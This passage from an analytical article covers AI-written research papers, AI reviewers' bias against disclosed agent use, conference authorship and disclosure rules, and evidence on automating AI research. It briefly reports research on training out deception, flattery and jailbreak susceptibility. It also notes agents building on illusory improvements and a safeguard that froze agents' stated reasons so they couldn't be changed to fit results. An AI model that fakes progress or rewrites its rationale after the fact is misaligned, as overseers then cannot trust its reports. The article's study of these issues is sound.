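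Admitting to AI assistance cost nothing measurable. For help with writing, code or research, the average rating stayed within 0.13 points of the rating for no AI use, on a scale of 0 to 10, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The other two statements did worse. These are the changes when the models gave a rating without writing a review first:

| AI reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did everything |
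|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Every model penalised a paper written entirely by AI. The penalty for the agent statement was significant only for Jev (a model that returns probabilities instead of text), Sonnet and Argon. Penalties were usually smaller when the models had to write a review first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty for an AI author fell from 4.12 points to 0.51, which suggests that much of the original penalty was an immediate reaction to the label.

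A difference of a tenth or two of a point can change a decision because many papers score close to the acceptance line. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer rates the papers and the top 27.4 percent are accepted. For the models with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher when the agent's work was disclosed than when the papers were reviewed again without disclosure.

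This gives authors a reason not to disclose an agent's work. Suppose a paper would otherwise be accepted, and its author cares only about acceptance. If disclosure raises the risk of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points, and getting caught means certain rejection, hiding the agent's work is more likely to get the paper accepted whenever the chance of getting caught is lower than that increase.

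Leysen and colleagues call the penalty a bias because the reviewers doubted the work without checking anything. But AI agents' papers still have serious faults fairly often, so a reviewer who can't inspect the code has some reason to trust them less. Still, the penalty falls only on authors who admit to using an agent, so it is a poor way to act on that doubt. The researchers suggest that venues collect disclosure statements without showing them to AI reviewers. Hiding the statements from human reviewers too would largely resolve Sakana AI's dilemma, since the organisers would know at once and readers would find out later.

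The study has clear limits. It used one wording for each level of AI use, and the statement that AI did everything was the only one admitting AI use in which the authors didn't accept responsibility for the content, so some of that penalty may be for the missing promise. Its reviewers were also all AI models. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating, so it remains unclear whether a label would have hurt Carl in 2025. (They disclose that Claude helped design their own experiment, wrote the code and drafted the text.)

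### Why venues want a human author

The author of a scientific paper gets credit for it, but also has to answer questions about it, correct it, and face the consequences if it is fraudulent. An AI system can answer questions, but a conference can't usefully ban it or damage its career.

For 2026, ICLR required a human author "for accountability" even when a language model had produced an entire piece of research. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, likewise doesn't accept AI systems as authors for 2027 and holds the human authors fully responsible.

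When a person is named as a paper's author, there is somebody to penalise, but that person may not be able to explain the paper or know whether it is right.

An employee who has read only the abstract of an AI-written paper can sign the same declaration of responsibility as someone who has checked the work. When Sakana AI's researchers examined the code for The AI Scientist's best workshop paper, they found that roughly 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could have made the results unreliable. They could report the problem because they had looked for it.

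If a reader later finds the overlap, the conference can punish the employee who signed the paper, but it can't get a useful explanation. The employee could ask the AI system whether the conclusions still hold, and a good system might well answer correctly, but the employee would have no way to tell whether it had.

Autoscience's staff couldn't always keep up with its internal studies, so this problem is more than hypothetical. Cowan told Buntz that research might soon build on work "that no human has ever read". Autoscience described a full code review for the submitted papers, and that kind of checking gives a human signature some value.

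When people write a paper, someone on the author list normally did each piece of the work and can explain it, even if some authors don't understand the whole paper. A professor may never have opened the student's code, and in a large collaboration nobody follows every part. A reasonable rule for AI-written papers would require the same coverage, with at least one named person having checked each important part, rather than only a promise to take responsibility.

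### ICLR's rules for 2026 and 2027

ICLR published its policy on language models for the 2026 conference in August 2025, almost six months after Autoscience's announcement. Authors had to disclose any use of a language model in the paper and on the submission form, and they remained responsible for everything in the paper. If a model invented a result or plagiarised a passage, the authors had violated the conference's code of ethics. A paper like Carl's would have been allowed only with a human author and a disclosure.

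During the review period, after complaints about machine-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive, undisclosed use of language models. This was difficult to enforce because programs that detect AI-written text make mistakes. The organisers therefore used these programs only to pick papers for closer inspection, and would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

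Careless papers were much easier to catch than papers that didn't disclose their use of AI. Autoscience's staff had corrected Carl's citations by hand, so a similar paper in 2026 could probably have broken the disclosure rule without anyone noticing.

Invented references were the easiest problem to catch. Edward Tian, who runs the AI-detection company GPTZero, told Fortune (2026) that his company had found 50 of them in papers under review at ICLR, and that the conference had since hired it to check submissions. ICLR also used software to look up each paper's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it.

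According to ICLR's account of its 2026 review process, the conference received 19,525 valid submissions, significantly more than in earlier years. About 18,000 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, slightly more than four each. The organisers rejected 779 papers for breaking procedural or content rules, and they attribute part of that high number to invented references. They accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4 percent of valid submissions but 39 percent of those that reached a decision, because authors withdrew more than 5,000.

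ICLR also ran two AI detectors on every review and alerted the responsible area chair when both classified a review as entirely machine-written. Machine-written papers and reviews together are a bigger problem for a conference than Carl's four short submissions.

Leysen and colleagues cite a study that found AI-use statements in 64 percent of the 2026 submissions. The other 36 percent presumably come from some authors who used no AI and some who didn't mention it. The second group was probably large, since none of the 160 statements Leysen and colleagues read from ICLR 2027 submissions reported using no AI. Twenty-four of them (15 percent) described AI doing research work largely on its own, such as running experiments or synthesising the literature. At a conference the size of ICLR 2026, that share would be about 2,900 papers.

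Those AI-use statements exist because ICLR made them compulsory for 2027. ICLR only recommends an ethics statement. The AI-use section doesn't count towards the page limit, so authors don't need to keep it short.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose using AI for tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It recommends disclosure, but does not require it, for tasks such as drafting parts of the paper, editing code and formatting references. This division is sensible because who designed the experiment matters more to readers than who polished the introduction. The boundary is blurry, though, because implementing a method is on the required list and writing software code is on the recommended one, and in machine learning these are often the same task.

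Carl's developers would have had to tick most of the items on the compulsory list, but readers might not have learned much from the resulting statement. "We used AI to propose hypotheses, implement methods and interpret results" could describe a researcher who asked a chatbot for advice or a system that did everything while its developers watched. Leysen and colleagues noticed this problem in real statements, many of which say that AI "assisted" with a task but not how much of it the AI did.

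ICLR's lists also have no question about how many projects the authors discarded, which matters for judging a system like Carl. The organisers could easily add one, but they would have to rely on the authors' honesty.

ICLR has also become stricter with reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a language model to submit the assessment they originally wrote themselves and their exchange with the model. The organisers suggest that reviewers skip the model and submit their own text. AISTATS forbids reviewers from generating reviews with AI.

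### STOC's videos

Theoretical computer scientists faced a different version of the problem, because AI systems had become very good at their kind of research. In August 2026, Uriel Feige observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at the field's major conferences, was becoming more frequent. He argued that conferences, journals and repositories should rethink their roles.

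STOC, one of the leading conferences in the field, adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says one reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names. The 2026 conference used double-blind review, according to STOC's *General Information*.

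The video is a much better test than a signed declaration of whether somebody understands the paper. The employee who had read only the abstract would struggle to make one. But a person could still rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, or explain a proof fluently without having checked it. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would take up reviewers' already scarce time.

The limit on submissions ties the number of papers to the number of people. Under a rule like STOC's, Autoscience's six employees could submit at most 30 papers to a conference, however many their systems wrote. Without such a limit, anyone with enough computing power could submit more papers than the reviewers could handle.

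Many conferences began hiding authors' names because reviewers may favour famous authors and universities. But showing the names makes a test like Autoscience's harder to run unnoticed, since reviewers could at least look up the submitters.

The rules haven't stopped submissions from rising. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 that the committee gives for the two previous editions. The increase shows how much pressure the organisers are under, but it doesn't show that the rules failed, because more people might have submitted without them.

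### A conference for AI authors

By contrast, Miyai and colleagues, who submitted a paper to Agents4Science, describe it as the first venue to require AI authorship. Stanford University and the company Together AI organised the conference, which was held online on 22 October 2025.

Agents4Science required an AI system to be the first author and to have contributed substantially to the planning, experiments and writing, while people could be co-authors. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), submitters also had to complete a checklist about how much AI had done at each stage. Three AI reviewers, based on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, assessed each of the 253 complete submissions. Human experts then read only the 79 with the best scores, and the committee accepted 48 papers, or 19 percent.

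This largely avoids the dispute about consent, because no person unknowingly reviewed an AI-written paper and software did most of the repetitive work. The checklist also covers the information that Carl's reviewers lacked. Accountability is less clear, because the first author is a system that nobody can hold responsible. That may be acceptable at a venue for studying AI-written research, where readers know that AI wrote the papers, but it would be a bad arrangement for a medical journal.

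Autoscience wanted the approval of ordinary reviewers who were judging Carl by the standards they applied to people. Acceptance at a separate conference for AI-written papers can show that a paper is better than other AI-written papers, but not whether it would compare well with human work.

Autoscience's own plan for a NeurIPS workshop was similar. Neither Buntz's April article nor Undark's article the following January mentions the workshop, and it is unclear whether the company submitted the proposal.

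## What the acceptances say about automating AI research

Even if Carl's papers were sound and new, they would show only that an AI system can write papers that a workshop accepts. To automate AI research, a system would also have to produce results that other people use and make the field progress faster, and publishing more papers doesn't always do either.

### Papers, useful results and faster progress

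| Claim | Evidence it would need | What exists for Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Carl writes acceptable papers | Acceptances, with the number of attempts behind them | Four acceptances from five known submissions, number of attempts unknown |
| Others use Carl's results | Independent groups building on a finding, or a measured gain in somebody's product | Neither Buntz nor Autoscience reports any |
| Carl speeds up AI research | The time needed to reach a fixed goal with and without such systems | Neither Buntz nor Autoscience reports any |

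AI could already produce acceptable papers quickly and cheaply in 2025. Scientific American reports that The AI Scientist took at most 15 hours to produce its best paper, and that Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, put the cost at about $140. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said a graduate student might spend a semester on a first workshop paper.

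The $140 figure excludes failed attempts. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Yamada and colleagues count 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 in applied areas, far more than the forty or so in their 2025 report. They made 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups to get three submissions, one of which scored well. If each attempt cost $140, the successful paper cost about $4,200, not counting the time people spent choosing. That is still much less than the cost of a semester of a student's time, though a student would also have learned from the work.

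A result counts as useful only if someone with no stake in Autoscience uses it. For example, another group might build a safety filter on Carl's probe for predicting refusals. Citations alone wouldn't show that a result is useful, since people may cite Carl's papers because an AI wrote them. Luo and colleagues did this when they used the acceptances to show that conferences don't automatically exclude AI-generated work.

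Speed is the hardest to show, because it requires knowing how fast the field would have moved anyway. Counting papers doesn't help. According to Buntz, research suggests that the number of AI and machine learning papers doubles roughly every 23 months, but researchers probably don't learn twice as much in that time.

### Ten years of research in one

Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that once a system can do research without human help, Autoscience can run many copies of it, potentially hundreds of thousands, all building on each other's work. He hoped this would condense ten years of AI research into one. In its March 2026 press release, Autoscience raised the target to compressing a decade "into months". It argued that many teams are now limited mainly by people's capacity to invent and test ideas, rather than by computing power or data.

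A simple formula shows how much work people would have to hand over. If AI takes on a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With *s* at 90 percent, the overall speedup can't exceed ten, however large *k* becomes. Doing ten years of research in one therefore requires automating at least 90 percent of the work, and doing it in six months requires at least 95 percent. The work includes waiting for experiments, and a week-long training run still takes a week when an AI system starts it, unless the system finds a shorter experiment. Cowan himself told Buntz in 2025 that people were better at long-range planning, which is hard to fit into the remaining 10 percent of the work.

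Running many agents and keeping the best result, which Cowan has recommended, has diminishing returns. If the quality of results follows a bell curve and the agents work independently, the best of 100 results will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4, so a thousand times as many agents add less than two standard deviations. Agents that share a language model also tend to have similar ideas, which reduces the gain further.

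Cowan's argument therefore depends mostly on agents building on each other's work. If each round starts from the best result of the previous one, small gains can accumulate, but so can mistakes. In the model-training contest that *Open-Endedness Bench* examined, agents mostly built on improvements that weren't real.

The most ambitious part of the argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the training of AI systems, which then become better at making such improvements. Cowan told Buntz in March 2026 that this had been a goal from the start, but using the system to improve its own training was still "on our roadmap". OpenAI had claimed a modest version the month before, describing its GPT-5.3-Codex model as "instrumental in creating itself" because staff had used early versions to debug training runs and manage deployment.

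### Autoscience after Carl

Autoscience's next public result came from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. The company said its system had won a silver medal in the Santa 2025 contest against 3,300 teams, and was the first fully autonomous system to place in a featured Kaggle contest with prize money.

Entrants in the *Santa 2025* contest had to pack between 1 and 200 Christmas tree shapes into the smallest possible square, according to a listing of the contest. They submitted a position and an angle for each tree, and no two trees could overlap. Entrants were solving a geometry puzzle, although Autoscience calls the contest a machine learning competition. The contest calendar clist.by labels it "optimization".

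A Kaggle silver medal can go to a team well below second place. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes winning one in a different contest, where his team finished 93rd of more than 6,000. Neither Buntz nor the press release gives Autoscience's rank. Lukyanenko's agents wrote essentially all of his code while he decided what to try, so an AI system that beats most Kaggle teams may be beating people who also use AI.

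Still, the medal is better evidence than the workshop acceptances in one respect. A program can measure the square and check for overlaps, so the result didn't depend on which reviewers Autoscience got. This also made the task unusually easy to automate. Kaggle had chosen the problem and defined success, so nobody had to decide whether the question was interesting, and the system could try layouts until the score stopped improving.

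Carl proposes hypotheses and writes them up, while Autoscience's new product, Mira, builds new ideas into the machine learning models that customers already run. Cowan told Buntz that once a system can do research by itself, ideas are plentiful and the hard part is putting them into practice. He said some companies take months, or more than a year, to adopt new research, which could cost them six or seven figures.

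In March 2026, Autoscience raised $14 million to sell this as a managed service to large companies. The venture capital firm General Catalyst led the round, and Toyota Ventures and Perplexity Fund were among the other investors. Autoscience said its first deployments were in finance, manufacturing and fraud detection.

Mira could supply the evidence that Carl's papers lack. A bank can measure whether its fraud model catches more fraud after an update, and it has good reason to check. But the press release names no customer and gives no measured improvement, and a bank that gained an advantage this way would probably not publicize it. The funding shows that investors expect the service to sell, but it isn't evidence that the service works.

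### Paper scores and newer models

Yamada and colleagues on Sakana AI's team have the most direct evidence on whether systems like Carl improve as language models do. They ran The AI Scientist with models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between 2023 and 2025, and had an automated reviewer score the papers. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers, and a model's release date accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). With the most recent models, the average paper approached the borderline for workshop acceptance.

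This suggests that the developers of an AI scientist can expect higher-scoring papers when they switch to a newer model, even if they change little else. A small company like Autoscience, which relied on other companies' models, would get much of the improvement without any work of its own.

How quickly scores will rise is much less certain. According to the supplement by Yamada and colleagues, each point in the graph averages three or six papers, and the sets of six cover only three ideas. The reported P value, below 0.00001, also looks too small. With the 13 points labelled in the graph, an R² of 0.517 would give a P value of about 0.006. The team presumably fitted individual papers or reviews instead of averages, but papers by one model on one idea aren't independent. The trend is probably real but less certain than the reported P value suggests.

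Release date is also a rough measure of a model's ability. In the team's tests on diffusion models, a type of image generator, papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.97 out of 10. Those written with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released about a month later, averaged 1.3. The graph includes no Llama models, and adding this one would probably have weakened the fit.

Sakana AI built its automated reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini. It agrees with conference decisions about as well as a second human committee does, but it makes different mistakes. In a test on 2025 ICLR papers, it accepted 52 percent of those the conference had rejected, whereas the human committees in the NeurIPS experiment accepted 17 percent of each other's rejected papers.

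A lenient reviewer wouldn't create a rising trend by itself, because leniency benefits old and new models alike, but a reviewer that rewards polish could. The models certainly differed in presentation. GPT-4o struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language researchers use, and turned only 16 of 51 diffusion ideas into finished papers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 37. Human reviewers could have shown how much of the trend came from polish, but they scored only three papers, all from one version of the system.

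Scores from automated reviewers have kept rising. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a system that starts from a problem set by a human expert and does the rest itself. Automated reviewers gave its papers higher average ratings than human papers from leading conferences. Such scores are not enough to show that AI had overtaken human researchers at writing papers by September 2026. The paper also reports that the system's methods consistently outperformed the best human-designed ones. This claim is more interesting because other researchers can test it by running the code.

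AI systems score lower on stricter tests, but newer models still do better than older ones. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, newer models passed the integrity check far more often. That experiment used different agents and a different standard from Sakana AI's, so it is good independent evidence that newer models are better at research as well as at writing papers.

### Automated research in late 2026

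By late 2026, AI had gone furthest in fields where a computer can check the answer. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution in mathematics and program search takes almost no resources, so systems can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. They have improved bounds on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so this approach doesn't carry over directly.

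In August 2026, Feige described AI-produced work in theoretical computer science that was comparable to full papers at the field's major conferences, whose standards are much higher than a workshop's.

Machine learning is somewhere between mathematics and biomedicine in how much of the research a computer can check. A computer can check whether a new method raises a score, but not whether the proposed explanation is right or the question was worth asking. The May 2026 survey *AutoResearch AI* reserves its higher levels of autonomy for systems whose results are credible without routine human checking. It places The AI Scientist a level below these, where AI does much of the work and people verify it. Carl would belong there too, because it has human checkpoints.

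*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows what AI can do in machine learning when the goal is measurable. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and check its score. It could also see the other agents' results and build on their code.

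The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent honest answers would have closed half the gap to 100. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across several benchmarks. That mean is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling at a single test.

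For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are closer to practical use than anything in Carl's papers, because a developer could apply the methods to another model and measure the effect.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents would cost around $130 for that time, not counting training hardware, while a researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200.

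The comparison is less fair than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never got to see its results or improve it, while the agents had many rounds of trial and error, which is bound to be an advantage on a problem with a clear score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the best would appear about 2.6 standard errors better than average.

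According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that as of mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

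Agents would be doing about 76 percent of OpenAI's research (3.1 out of 4.1 workdays) if a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a person's, which is doubtful. On the same assumption, Cowan's tenfold increase would take nine agent-workdays for every human one. eWeek points out that OpenAI's figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People hand over more work when help is readily available, including jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The figure is therefore only weak evidence about how much faster the research goes, though it is strong evidence that researchers at a leading laboratory find agents useful.

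### Whether the workshop papers were an early sign

In April 2025, Carl's acceptances alone gave little reason to conclude that AI would soon do a large share of research, although that conclusion would have been broadly right.

Suppose a reader had considered rapid and slow automation equally likely before Carl's papers were accepted. The acceptances were quite possible either way, since writing a plausible short paper is much easier than driving a field forward. If they were 80 percent likely given rapid automation and 60 percent likely given slow automation, they should have raised the reader's estimate of the chance of rapid automation from 50 to about 57 percent (0.8 / 1.4). These percentages are made up, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that would justify a big change of mind.

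Getting papers accepted at the workshops also required a different ability from the one behind the main advances of 2026, and a system may be good at one and poor at the other. Carl had to persuade a few reviewers who couldn't check its results. The agents of Chen and colleagues, like the systems that improved mathematical bounds, had to raise a score calculated by a computer, and they could keep trying.

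Carl's rate of improvement was more useful for forecasting than any single success. According to Autoscience, people stopped helping with the related-work section after the first paper, and within about two months Carl had gone from short papers to a full-length one. This was evidence of change, though it came from one company's description of a handful of papers. Sakana AI's graph, despite its faults, was useful because it also gave evidence of change.

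Autoscience's staff couldn't always keep up with their systems' papers. Chen and colleagues later had the same problem with their agents, which produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. They therefore required each agent, before training, to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. They then froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its reasons to fit the result. These papers helped people keep track of what the agents were doing, rather than being the product of the research as Carl's were.

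### The role of human scientists

Clune expects the most dramatic change. He told Scientific American that there would be "a lot of slop and garbage" at first, but that AI systems would eventually be far better at science than people, who might become curators of discoveries they hadn't made. In a 2026 paper, he, Yamada and colleagues argue that once something begins to work in machine learning, even badly, more computing power and better models often take it past human level within a few years. They allow for exceptions, such as AI systems' tendency to be confidently wrong, and say it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. Clune helped create The AI Scientist and has reason to be enthusiastic, but he was right about the early slop, and progress since then has mostly supported his longer-term forecast.

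Maria Liakata, who works on natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that The AI Scientist had no "real novelty". She expects people and agents to work together, with the human able to "scrutinize and contribute to the process".

Recent evidence supports the need for human scrutiny more than the need for human contributions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the human suggestions didn't help on a well-defined problem. But people had decided which ten behaviours to study and which benchmarks to use, and no run tested whether the agents could make those choices. Human scrutiny still matters because even the best agents' papers fail integrity checks.

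Nihar Shah told Undark that people would still have a role even if AI scientists became extremely capable, but that it was "not entirely clear" how much would be left for them to do. His own research fits that answer. He and his colleagues found that somebody needs to audit AI systems' logs and code, and then built a program to do much of the auditing.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, is more worried about whether people should want automated research. He told Undark that AI tools which make scientists better at their work are great, but that "automating ourselves out of the process is terrible", and asked how to do one without the other. This is difficult because the same tools do both. Each researcher who hands an agent one more task usually gains from it, and no single step looks like the one that removes people from science. Sakana AI has said that scientists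 will instead "move up the food chain", while Cowan has said he expects AI systems to drive most research eventually. Both companies sell the idea of automated research, so both claims deserve about equal caution.

David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, doubts that these systems are doing science. He accepts that they can find connections among more variables than people could handle. But he regards science as a shared human practice of interpretation and negotiation, which depends on the researchers' values and biases and on who gets to take part, and he thinks a model trained to predict answers captures only a small part of that practice.

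This objection is weak against a particular result, since a correct proof is correct whoever or whatever found it, but much stronger against the choice of questions. Leslie points out that some people's questions have never been answered because nobody asked them, and the published literature that an AI system learns from has those gaps. Cheaper research could help fill the gaps if someone pays for it. Autoscience's first customers wanted help with finance, manufacturing and fraud detection.
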